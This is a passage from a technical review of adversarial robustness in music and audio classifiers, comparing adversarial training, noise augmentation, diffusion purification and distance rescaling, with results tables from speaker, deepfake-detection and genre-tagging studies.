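A music service also trains its classifier on one kind of recording and receives others. Its labelled catalogue may come from a few record companies, while users upload home recordings, live versions and old transfers from vinyl. Music by new artists also differs from the training data, and accuracy on GTZAN fell sharply when Kereliuk and colleagues cleaned the dataset and put different artists in the training and test sets. The bird results give some reason to hope that adversarial training would improve accuracy in this situation, or at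 least reduce it less than a test on familiar artists suggests.

Adversarial training is more likely to help with differences in recording than with differences between artists. A microphone, an equaliser or an MP3 encoder changes many parts of a spectrogram slightly, much as adversarial perturbations do, especially those made with the filters of Dettmer and colleagues. A different singer changes the sound far more than any sensible perturbation budget allows. If a model has learned to recognise pop by four particular voices, those voices are strong cues that small perturbations don't disturb, so adversarial training doesn't discourage the model from relying on them.

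The music experiments so far don't settle the question. Kereliuk and colleagues kept the artists in the training and test sets separate in their retraining experiment and still lost accuracy on unperturbed audio, but their training method had several other problems. Hoedt and colleagues may have tested their emotion models on audio similar to the training data, since some test excerpts could come from the same films. The accuracy their models lost on unperturbed audio could therefore be the usual loss when training and test data are similar.

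A direct test would be to train an ordinary tagger and an adversarially trained one on the same songs, then score both, without any attack, on three sets of new tracks: tracks by artists in the training data, tracks by unfamiliar artists from the same catalogue, and tracks from a different catalogue. If distribution shift explains the gain on bird sounds, the adversarially trained tagger should compare least favourably with the ordinary one on the familiar artists and most favourably on the other catalogue. Training each model several times, and including a version of the adversarial recipe with ε = 0, would show whether the perturbations caused any gain.

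## Does training against one attack protect against others?

Adversarial training usually gives some protection against attacks that change a recording in the same way as the training attack and by the same amount or less. Protection against other changes is inconsistent, and the few audio studies that tested it found anything from a clear gain to a loss. Their results are also hard to interpret, since a weak attack can make a model look robust.

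### Why a robust score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of recordings that a model labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An attack tries only some of those perturbations, so it can miss one that would cause an error. Measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and adding another attack can lower it but not raise it. Dettmer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest formal verification, in which a program proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. None of the music experiments includes such a proof.

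Suppose PGD fools a classifier on 50 of 100 songs and a second attack fools it on 40, including 15 that PGD missed. Accuracy is 50% under PGD and 60% under the second attack, but the classifier labels only 35 songs correctly under both.

Liu and colleagues tested their perceptual model as a defence, scoring music models by their worst result over several attacks. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training on the audio itself, and two versions of adversarial training that limit the perturbation by how far it moves MERT's internal features, with an add-on trained on top.

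| Training | Genre accuracy, clean | Genre accuracy, worst case | Cover-song mAP, clean | Cover-song mAP, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.828 | 0.035 | 0.845 | 0.021 |
| Adversarial, on the audio | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0.820 | 0.315 |
| Adversarial, simpler add-on | 0.812 | 0.402 | 0.831 | 0.415 |
| Adversarial, perceptual model | 0.818 | 0.465 | 0.835 | 0.535 |

Standard adversarial training raised genre accuracy under attack from 0.035 to 0.330 and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. That is a far better result than Kereliuk and colleagues got on the same task. But Liu and colleagues don't report which attacks they used, or the attacks' budgets and step counts, so we can't tell how far the true scores lie below these. If the test attacks measured perturbations by the same perceptual distance as the last training method, they would also favour that method.

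### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient, so they can fail against a network that is easy to fool but has no usable gradient. This is called gradient masking. The guitar tagger in the earlier worked example had a score of 0.3, which a perturbation of 0.05 per input lowered to −0.1. Multiplying all its weights by 100 would raise the score to 30, and the same perturbation would lower it to −10, so the tagger would be exactly as easy to fool as before. But its probability p would be so close to 1 that a computer using 32-bit numbers would round it to 1. The gradient of the loss, −(1 − p) · w, would then be zero, so FGSM would change nothing and the tagger would appear robust. An attacker who followed the gradient of the score, which is w, would still fool it.

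Rounding steps inside a model have a similar effect because their output is flat almost everywhere. A loss that ignores some mistakes, such as the asymmetric loss of Heinrich and colleagues, also has a similar effect.

Black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs, and transfer attacks don't rely on the model's gradient, so they can reveal problems with a white-box attack. The white-box attack has more information, so it is failing if either of the others does better with the same budget. In Liu and colleagues' MAIA experiments, two standard black-box attacks reduced an undefended genre classifier's accuracy to 0.704 and 0.654, while PGD, a white-box attack, reduced it further to 0.551, as expected.

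Alavi (2026), in *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, checked detectors of synthetic speech for gradient masking. In all twelve retrained configurations, attacks on the detector itself did more damage than attacks transferred from an ordinary detector, so there was no sign of masking.

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, though, because many perturbations transfer poorly anyway. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found that inaudible attacks on one speech-cleaning network had almost no effect on others, even other versions of the same design. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested two attacks across 60 image detectors and found average transfer success rates of only 7% and 20%. Transfer worked better between detectors with the same architecture, pretraining or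 training data. For a music classifier, a good source of attacks is therefore an ordinarily trained copy of the same network.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network that trains only on FGSM examples learns to classify recordings perturbed by the full distance ε, but not those perturbed by less. Its loss can then become high between the clean recording and that distance, or its gradient at the clean recording can point in a direction that doesn't fool the network. Either fault produces catastrophic overfitting, which shows up under an attack that takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

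Testing with FGSM can make a model look more robust than it is, even when the model has had no adversarial training. In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026), a transformer that recognises spoken commands kept 91% accuracy under FGSM but only 54% under PGD. Against a speaker verification system in the same paper, FGSM succeeded about 9% of the time and PGD 99.6%.

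The most detailed comparison in audio is in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (Jati, Hsu and colleagues, 2020). They trained a small CNN to tell 251 speakers apart and attacked the waveform with a budget of ε = 0.002, which gives about 30 dB. Adversarial training used the same budget and left half of each batch clean. The scores are averages over ten runs.

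| Test | Ordinary training | FGSM training | Ten-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| FGSM | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| C&W, maximum norm | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| C&W, Euclidean norm | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by twelve points and barely improved robustness. The network also failed against FGSM on new recordings, so this isn't a textbook case of catastrophic overfitting. Jati and colleagues don't report its accuracy on attacked training recordings, which would show whether it had learned to resist FGSM only there.

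Another of their models, trained with a penalty on abrupt changes in the output, scored 0.44 under FGSM but 0.00 under PGD, so testing only with FGSM would have made the training look successful.

The ordinary network's accuracy under FGSM rose at first as the perturbation budget grew, which is a sign that FGSM overstated its robustness. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget contains every perturbation in a smaller one. The rise probably happened because a single long step overshoots.

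### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) treats resisting attackers who know nothing about the defence as the minimum requirement. For adversarial training, the obvious adjustment is to attack the retrained model using its own gradients, as all the later music experiments did. The attacker can also change the loss, the number of steps and the starting points.

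Random restarts help an attack when the loss surface is bumpy. If each start has a 20% chance of finding a successful perturbation for a song, ten independent starts have about an 89% chance of finding at least one.

More steps make an attack stronger until it converges. The PGD-trained speaker model scored 48% against ten steps, 45% against 20 and 43% against 100. The decline was slowing, so that attack was probably close to its limit. Alavi's filter attack was still getting stronger at 1,500 steps. Tripling the steps raised the error of detectors trained on worst-case filters from 32.3% to 36.1%, and that of detectors trained on random filters from 38.8% to 41.8%. Both kinds of detector were less robust than they had seemed, but the gap between them narrowed only from 6.5 to 5.7 points.

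The choice of loss matters when attacking the emotion models of Hoedt and colleagues. Suppose someone limited the models' ratings to the range from 0 to 1, and an excerpt's true rating for tension was 0.9. An attack that raises the squared error of the unlimited output might push the rating up to 5, which the limit would reduce to 1, an error of only 0.1. An adaptive attacker would push the rating down instead, for an error of up to 0.9. The limited model would look very robust against the original attack, partly because that attack raises the error of the output before the limit is applied.

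### Larger budgets and other norms

Protection weakens gradually as test perturbations grow larger than those used in training, both in the speaker study and with Dettmer and colleagues' instrument filters. The PGD-trained speaker model still performed better than the other models at every strength tested.

Changing the norm is a more serious problem, since Euclidean C&W left the PGD-trained model with an accuracy of 0.09. *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025) gives the conventional view that a model which withstands PGD is robust to all other gradient-based attacks. The table above supports this only within the maximum norm, where C&W did less damage than PGD.

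A guarantee for a maximum-norm limit doesn't carry over to a Euclidean budget that allows larger changes to individual samples. In the earlier example of three seconds of music, a Euclidean budget at 40 dB let an attacker change one sample by 219 times the maximum-norm limit of 0.001. The largest Euclidean budget that fits inside that limit is only 0.001, an SNR of about 87 dB.

Even so, the accuracy of 0.09 probably exaggerates the failure. Euclidean C&W has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so it can fool almost any model with a large enough change. Jati and colleagues report an average SNR of about 75 dB for this attack but don't say which model it refers to. If it refers to the PGD-trained model, the perturbations would nearly always fit inside the 30 dB budget from training, unless almost all their energy fell on one or two samples. True accuracy within that budget would then be close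 to 0.09, and the PGD score of 0.43 would be far too high. More likely, the 75 dB figure comes from the undefended model, and fooling the retrained one took larger changes. A fair test would compare the norms at equal SNR, which the SNR rule of Lu and colleagues allows.

### From spectrogram to waveform

Attacks can also transfer between models that take different kinds of input. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues attacked a genre classifier that takes spectrograms, converted the altered spectrograms back into audio, and fed the waveforms to a second network. They trained both networks on GTZAN, shuffling its 1,000 excerpts into three folds and using two for training and one for testing. Each network classified 21 overlapping five-second segments per excerpt, and a majority vote over the segments determined the excerpt's label.

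They rebuilt the sound from plain spectrograms using the phase of the original recording. For unattacked music, the reconstruction was almost perfect, at over 90 dB. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Clean | After FGSM | After BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram network, plain spectrogram | 75.8 | 17.4 | 11.6 |
| Spectrogram network, mel spectrogram | 81.9 | 19.3 | 12.1 |
| Waveform network, sound rebuilt from the plain spectrogram | 78.5 | 28.0 | 33.9 |

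BIM did more damage than FGSM to the spectrogram network but less to the waveform network. The size of the perturbations may explain this. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 14.6 dB for FGSM and 20.2 dB for BIM, so the FGSM perturbations were almost twice as large in amplitude. Four listeners compared pairs of original and attacked excerpts over a desktop computer's speakers and heard a difference every time. Most described it as a small background noise that didn't obscure the genre.

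Sound rebuilt from the attacked mel spectrograms has a higher SNR, at 43 to 44 dB, but this is measured against a rebuilt version of the clean music that was already very noisy, with an SNR of about 9 dB. Koerich and colleagues therefore didn't test the rebuilt attacks on the waveform network.

Their experiment has no control with random noise. A network trained on fewer than 700 clean excerpts might lose some accuracy at 15 or 20 dB with any kind of noise. In the sound-event experiments of Subramanian and colleagues, white noise at 20 dB changed only 13% of the labels, so random noise alone probably doesn't explain a fall from 78% to 34%, though it could account for part of it. The team also didn't turn the rebuilt sound back into a spectrogram and retest the first network on it, so it's unclear whether the attack survives conversion to sound and back.

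Neither network had adversarial training, but the waveform and spectrogram budgets differ, so training within one doesn't guarantee robustness within the other. The bird-sound budget lets each spectrogram cell change by about 1.3 dB, if the scale is in decibels. A waveform perturbation can exceed that limit wherever its amplitude is more than about 16% of the music's. Even at an overall signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, this will happen in nearly empty high-frequency bands. Conversely, raising every spectrogram cell by 1.3 dB only raises the music's amplitude by 16%, which is harmless to a listener. On the waveform, that is a perturbation with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 16 dB, much larger than most waveform attacks allow.

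### Noise, filters and internal features

Heinrich and colleagues found that training against attacks on the labels protected the network's internal features even better than it protected the labels. Alavi's experiments with synthetic speech show that training against one attack can also make a model more vulnerable to another.

Alavi's detectors decide whether a voice is real. The Malafide attack learns one short filter that makes fake speech pass as real and applies it to every fake recording. The score is the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the detector rejects real voices as often as it accepts fake ones. Lower is better, and 50% is chance. One detector trained on single-step additive noise at 30 dB, and another trained on a bank of eight filters that the program kept updating to fool the current detector. The figures are averages over five runs.

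| Training | Benchmark, clean | Benchmark, filter attack | Real-world recordings, clean | Real-world recordings, filter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 37.2% |
| Adversarial, additive noise | 1.4% | 6.4% | 11.5% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, filters | 1.5% | 5.1% | 13.1% | 27.8% |

On the benchmark, noise training more than halved the error under an attack not used in training. But on real-world recordings, the detector did worse after noise training than after ordinary training in four of five runs. Alavi tried only one untuned version of noise training, so a better one might do less harm. The benefit of filter training over ordinary training is also uncertain with five runs (p = 0.13).

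A filter is a very large change by the standards of additive noise. Alavi's filters add to the original signal a copy with an altered spectrum, whose energy can reach a quarter or all of the signal's energy, depending on the setting. For a sound with a flat spectrum, that is an SNR of 6 dB or 0 dB, so training on noise at 30 dB covers almost none of this range. Filter training did carry over to a related attack. On separate validation data, the ordinary detector had an error of 57% under a non-linear filter, and the filter-trained one had 30%.

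Malafide filters only the fake speech, so a detector could pass such a test by rejecting anything that sounds filtered. When Alavi applied the attack filter to the real speech too, detectors trained on worst-case filters and those trained on random filters had similar errors of about 25%, which is evidence against this shortcut.

Choosing when to stop training mattered even more than the training method. When Alavi picked the stopping point using fake voices from speech generators absent from the training data, the ordinary detector's error under attack on the validation data dropped from 47% to 18%. The result comes from three runs on the same collection of speech that guided the choice, and Alavi hasn't yet repeated the experiment on the test sets.

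The usual proposal for wider protection is to train on several attacks at once. *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) observes that most defences are trained to resist one particular kind of attack, and favours training on examples made against several models. *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (2020) varies the loss that the attack tries to increase. Neither approach prepares a model for kinds of change missing from its training examples.

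### Pitch, tempo and rewritten music

Some changes that listeners hardly care about lie outside any reasonable perturbation budget. Raising a song by half a semitone multiplies every frequency by about 1.03, so a 440 Hz tone becomes 453 Hz. The two waves are completely out of step within 40 milliseconds. Over a whole song, the difference between the original and the shifted version has about 1.4 times the norm of the original, an SNR of −3 dB. Two unrelated songs of equal norm differ by the same amount, so a budget large enough for the pitch shift would also let an attacker replace the song with another.

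Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, tested a genre classifier on pitch shifts. They took a network with convolutional and recurrent layers, already trained for tagging, and retrained it to classify genre on GTZAN and on FMA-small, which has 8,000 clips in eight genres. They then shifted the pitch of the test clips by up to five semitones in either direction, in steps of about a fifth of a semitone, using commercial software that keeps the tempo constant.

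Accuracy was highest without a pitch shift, at 88.0% on GTZAN and 61.9% on FMA-small. It fell as the shift grew, as expected, because large shifts distort the sound of the instruments. But it also peaked at whole semitones and dipped halfway between them, so the classifier was evidently using the exact tuning of the music. This pattern was strong in pop, slight in rock and almost absent in jazz. Qin and Lerch suggest that electronic instruments default to a concert pitch of 440 Hz, whereas the tuning of acoustic instruments varies, so the network is trained on more varied tuning in genres that use them.

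Training on pitch-shifted clips as well removed the dips, and accuracy stayed roughly constant, with some noise. The researchers warn that shifting training clips only by whole semitones, as is common, could leave the weakness in place. Their curves also understate what an attacker could do, because they show the average accuracy at each shift, whereas an attacker could try all 60 shifts on each song and keep whichever one works.

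Nobody seems to have tested whether adversarial training on small perturbations reduces this dependence on tuning, or whether it protects against the tempo changes that fooled Sturm's rhythm classifier or against MAIA's rewritten passages. There is little reason to expect it to help much, because none of these changes resembles the training examples.

### The minimum test for a music study

To support a claim of robustness, a music study would need at least the following:

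1. Attack the ordinary and the retrained model within the same stated budgets, over several training runs, and report clean scores for both.
2. Use PGD with more steps than in training and several random starts, and show that doubling the steps hardly changes the score.
3. Add an attack with a different loss, and one that doesn't need the retrained model's gradient. Count a song as robust only if it survives all of them.
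4. Raise the budget until accuracy falls to zero, to show that the attack works.
5. Test a different norm, input type or transformation if the claim extends beyond the kind of change used in training.

| Music study | Fixed budget | Attack steps, test and training | Random restarts | Second attack on the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kereliuk and colleagues | No | Up to 50, and 1 | None reported | No |
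| Hoedt and colleagues | Yes | Up to 1,000, and 50 | No | No |
| Dettmer and colleagues | Yes | Not stated | None reported | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, but unnamed |

None of the four meets this standard. Dettmer and colleagues compared their attack with a gradient-free random search, but only on the ordinary models. Hoedt and colleagues came closest, with a long attack and ten training runs per model. They ran the attack only once on each model because it starts from zero and always gives the same result. Ten random starts would have taken ten times as long, which is feasible with only 36 test excerpts.

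## Is it better than ordinary augmentation or other defences?

Against an attacker who can compute the classifier's gradients, adversarial training does far better than training on random noise or filtering the input. For the noise and processing that music meets in ordinary use, plain augmentation takes much less computation and is probably the better choice. Two other defences work without changing the classifier's training. One cleans each recording with a generative model, and the other rescales the distances inside a recommender. Both worked fairly well against informed attackers, but the evidence for the first comes from speech.

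### Random and worst-case perturbations

Ordinary augmentation trains a model on randomly altered copies of its recordings. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions using Mixture of Class Specific Experts* (2023) uses "corruption robustness" to mean average performance under changes that don't depend on the classifier. Adversarial training instead prepares a model for the worst case.

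Random changes to a linear classifier's input mostly cancel out, so the gap between their effect and that of a worst-case perturbation of the same size grows with the number of input values. If the weights are w and a recording's score is m above the decision boundary, the smallest perturbation that flips the label has norm m/‖w‖. Random noise of norm R, spread over d input values, typically moves the score by R‖w‖/√d. For 95% of noisy copies to keep their label, 1.64 · R‖w‖/√d must be at most m, so the noise can be up to √d/1.64 times as large as the smallest perturbation that flips the label.

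Three seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second have 48,000 values, so that ratio is about 134, or 42.5 dB. A classifier that is right on 95% of copies with noise at 10 dB could still fail under a perturbation at about 52 dB, which hardly anyone would hear. Deep networks aren't linear, so the figure is only a guide. The same calculation for a filter with 128 gains gives a ratio of about 7, or 17 dB. That may be why, in the experiments of Dettmer and colleagues and of Alavi, random filters came closer to matching the effect of calculated ones than random noise usually comes to matching the effect of PGD.

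Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, tested how much training with noise helps speech recognisers resist attack. They trained four recognisers with and without added background noise, reverberation and speed changes. They used the C&W attack on 300 recordings per model to try to make it produce a transcript they had chosen.

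| Recogniser | Word errors on noisy speech, plain → augmented | Attack success, plain → augmented |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% |
| Seq2seq 1 | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88.3% → 74.0% |
| Seq2seq 2 | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98.3% → 96.0% |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% |

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that augmentation improves adversarial robustness and should be routine. The advice seems reasonable because augmentation did no serious harm, but the gain is small. The recogniser that improved most still produced the attacker's transcript three times in four, and the peak of the perturbation needed to fool it rose by about 3 dB.

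Adversarial training doesn't reliably make models robust to common corruptions either. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), ordinary adversarial training made image classifiers worse on these corruptions, especially fog and contrast changes. But *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that it can help. Adversarial training is therefore a poor substitute for augmentation if the problem is noisy recordings.

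### Taggers under everyday changes

Won and colleagues also tested their tagging networks on music altered in ways that none of the networks had been trained on. They shifted the pitch by a semitone, sped the music up or slowed it down by a factor of 1.41, compressed the dynamic range, and added white noise as 10% or 40% of the mix. If the noise and music were equally strong before mixing, the SNR was about 19 or 3.5 dB.

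Dynamic range compression reduced performance the least and the heavier noise reduced it the most. The ranking of the networks changed with the deformation. Musicnn, whose filters were designed to ignore pitch, handled changes of speed well but was relatively vulnerable to pitch shifts. A network that takes the raw waveform as input did well under light noise and badly under heavy noise. The Harmonic CNN, which stacks a sound's harmonics in its input, was the most robust to everything except heavy noise. The team plots these results without giving numbers, so the size of the drops can only be estimated roughly.

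Newer models are still vulnerable to noise. Plachouras, Benetos and Pauwels (2025), in *Learning Music Audio Representations With Limited Data*, trained five music models on between five minutes and about 8,000 minutes of music, froze them, and trained small classifiers on their features. Adding white noise at 0 dB to the test recordings greatly reduced the scores of all five, even after training on the full collection. The researchers think a person could probably still do the same tasks in such noise. Training a model to ignore noise doesn't guarantee that it will perform well in extreme noise. Plachouras, Alonso-Jiménez and Bogdanov (2023), in *mir_ref*, compared seven music representations and found that two trained to ignore noise did poorly at detecting a track's key in extreme noise, while two others stayed largely stable.

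Foundation models, which learn from large amounts of unlabelled music, seem to have different weaknesses. *MuQ-Eval* (2026) scores the quality of generated music using features from one such model, MuQ. It rated the original above the damaged copy for 99% of clips with noise at 10 dB, but only about half the time for pitch shifts, which is no better than chance. The features are evidently sensitive to noise but barely sensitive to pitch, so a tagger built on them may be stable when someone transposes a song. In *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* (2025), fingerprinting systems built on MuQ and MERT recognised altered recordings better than systems trained from scratch, but remained weak against spectral filtering, the kind of change Dettmer and colleagues used as an attack. None of these studies attacked the models through their gradients.

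Augmentation is limited to changes that leave the label correct, so *What Makes a Good Layer?* (2026) excludes pitch shifts for key and chord tasks and time stretching for rhythm tasks. A model designed to handle a change may not need augmentation for it. For example, Dugelay and colleagues trained their AI-music detector only on unaltered tracks, and its ROC-AUC stayed above 0.93 on every dataset after changes of speed.

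### Domain-adversarial training on noisy music

Videos often mix music with speech, applause or traffic, and few people tag such recordings. In *Music Auto-Tagging with Robust Music Representation Learned via Domain Adversarial Training*, Joung and Lee try to use untagged noisy music to help a tagger trained on clean tagged music. Training has three phases:

1. A feature extractor learns general features from MTG-Jamendo tracks, some mixed with noise. Its loss pulls together the features of two altered versions of one track.
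2. A domain classifier learns to tell from these features whether a recording is clean or noisy, while the extractor stays fixed.
3. The extractor trains further, together with a new layer that predicts 50 tags. Now the domain classifier stays fixed, and its reversed gradient trains the extractor to hide the noise.

The noisy recordings are MagnaTagATune clips mixed with one, two or four AudioSet sounds at a random SNR between −10 and 10 dB. The table gives average precision on test clips mixed with one AudioSet sound.

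| Training | Clean | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean music with tags | 0.372 | 0.195 | 0.221 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.369 | 0.217 | 0.242 | 0.228 | 0.108 |
| Domain-adversarial, extra untagged music | 0.372 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.235 | 0.111 |
| Tags for the noisy music too | 0.383 | 0.290 | 0.329 | 0.309 | 0.224 |

Domain-adversarial training improved the scores between 0 and 10 dB with no real loss on clean music. The gains were similar or slightly smaller with noises from a different collection. But the scores in the last row were much higher throughout, and domain-adversarial training closed only about a quarter of the gap between the first and last rows.

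The last row shows the result of ordinary noise augmentation, which anyone with a tagged catalogue can do. Joung and Lee call it an "oracle" because real noisy videos have no tags, but they made their noisy clips by adding noise to tagged music, so the original tags still apply. Noise augmentation beat domain-adversarial training by a wide margin. The latter makes sense mainly when a service has a lot of noisy music that it can't tag and can't imitate by adding noise to tagged music.

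The fixed domain classifier may be limiting the method. Joung and Lee froze it because training everything together lowered performance, but an extractor can learn to fool one fixed classifier without removing the traces of noise that a new classifier would find. Oddly, every model did worse at 10 dB, where the noise is weaker, than at 5 or 0 dB. The paper doesn't explain this, so comparisons between models are safer than comparisons between noise levels.

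### Cleaning the recording first

Subramanian and colleagues showed in experiments that low-pass filtering, smoothing and downsampling can erase a faint perturbation. But an attacker who expects these steps can include them when computing gradients.

A diffusion model offers a stronger way to clean the input. Such a model learns to remove noise from sound step by step. AudioPure, the method in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, first adds noise to the incoming recording x:

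x′ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · z

Here z is random noise and ᾱ is slightly below 1. The noise masks the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes both. By default, AudioPure uses only three of 200 noise steps, and it does not require retraining the classifier.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on ten spoken digits. The PGD attacks ran for 100 steps with full knowledge of the defence, while FAKEBOB only queries the system. Adversarial training used ten-step PGD under the maximum norm.

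| Defence | Clean | PGD, maximum norm | PGD, Euclidean norm | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Downsampling | 99 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Low-pass filter | 100 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 84 | 84 | 86 |

Downsampling and filtering gave no useful protection against an attacker who knew about them. AudioPure withstood PGD better than adversarial training did, particularly under the norm that adversarial training hadn't used, but it did somewhat worse on clean recordings and against FAKEBOB.

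The amount of added noise has to suit the attack. With one purification step, AudioPure kept 94% accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.002 but 0% at ε = 0.016. With five purification steps, it kept 84% at ε = 0.002 and 69% at ε = 0.016. More noise also removes more of the speech, so ten purification steps cut accuracy at ε = 0.002 to 67%. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) and *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describe later methods that choose the amount of noise for each recording.

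The 84% is an upper bound. The attack computes its gradient through a long random process by numerically solving a second equation, which can introduce errors. Averaging the gradient over more random draws barely changed the result, which is reassuring, but a better attack might still lower the figure.

Music would be harder to clean than spoken digits, because the diffusion model must learn what clean recordings sound like. On a second speech dataset the team had to train the diffusion model further, and accuracy still fell from 100% to 91% on clean recordings and reached only 61% under attack. Music is far more varied than either dataset. Passing a track through a generative model could also erase the traces that detectors of AI-generated music rely on, or add new ones.

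The same paper also provides a guarantee through randomised smoothing. The program classifies 100,000 noisy copies of a recording and chooses the most common label. If that label has a large enough lead, a theorem gives a Euclidean distance within which no perturbation can change the result. At a distance of 0.25, almost the budget of the Euclidean attack above, AudioPure's provable accuracy was 40%, and that of a classifier trained on noisy speech was 39%. Random noise can therefore give worst-case protection, provided the program also adds it when it classifies. But that much noise greatly reduced accuracy, and even at distance zero the guarantee covered only 45% and 49% of recordings, respectively.

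### Rescaling distances in a recommender

The Soundpark recommender has no parameters to train, so Hoedt and colleagues changed its distances instead, in the recommender study mentioned earlier. Their method, mutual proximity, replaces the distance between songs x and t with a measure of how close each is from the other's point of view:

MP(x, t) = (number of songs farther from x than t is, and also farther from t than x is) / n

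Here n is the number of songs, and a high value means the two songs are neighbours. A hub song t may be the nearest song to x, but if 4,000 of 5,000 songs are closer to t than x is, MP can't exceed 0.2. The hub is therefore no longer recommended for x.

On 5,000 Soundpark songs, rescaling helped even before any attack. The number of hubs fell from 202 to 3, and the share of songs that were never recommended fell from 33.3% to 8.2%. Retrieval accuracy, measured as the share of recommendations matching the song's genre, rose slightly from 43.7% to 47.7%.

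The attack from earlier work turned 44.1% of songs into new hubs at an average of 39 dB. The team then gave the attacker knowledge of the defence:

| Attack on the defended recommender | Songs turned into hubs | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Old objective, stops only when the defended system is fooled | 2.5% | 28.3 dB |
| Objective that approximates MP | 0.4% | 42.9 dB |
| The same, with no penalty on the perturbation's size | 5.7% | 20.4 dB |

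Successful songs also gained less, appearing in about 26 recommendation lists on average instead of 42.

These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. An attack objective built around MP should do at least as well as the old one, but it succeeded less often when it included a size penalty. MP counts songs, so it has no useful gradient, and the team approximated it with a function that goes flat when distances differ a lot. An attacker with a better approximation might do more damage. The tests also count an attack as a success only if the song reaches 25 lists, so raising a song from two lists to 20 would count as a failure.

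Computing MP exactly takes time proportional to the square of the catalogue size, though faster approximations exist. The defence also covers only attacks that create hubs, so it wouldn't stop someone from making one particular song look similar to another.

### Choosing a method

A music service should start with ordinary augmentation. Adding noise, MP3 compression and filtering to tagged tracks takes few resources, and the service can then test on real uploads whether it is enough. Adversarial training becomes worthwhile when uploaders gain something by fooling the classifier and could obtain the model or a close copy. A recommender that compares songs by distance can use mutual proximity even if nobody attacks it, because the method spreads recommendations over more artists.

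Purification suits a service that can't retrain its classifier, perhaps because it bought the model from another company. It adds computation for every recording, whereas adversarial training adds a large amount once, during training. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, AudioPure with three steps raised the time to classify a one-second clip from 0.10 to 1.02 seconds. If ordinary training of a tagger takes 20 hours on the same card, training on ten-step PGD would add about 200 hours. At AudioPure's speed, purifying roughly 3,300 four-minute songs would take as long. Processing in batches or cleaning only short excerpts would change that number, but a large service would reach it quickly.

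Purification leaves the classifier unchanged, so it reveals little about whether the classifier bases its decisions on the music. Deformations that keep the label, like those Won and colleagues used, need little computation and are easy to interpret, but they miss weaknesses that white-box attacks find. For a model that relies on musical qualities, training on musicians' ratings is worth trying before adversarial training, because it made the interpretable emotion model about as robust as adversarial training did, without using any attacks.
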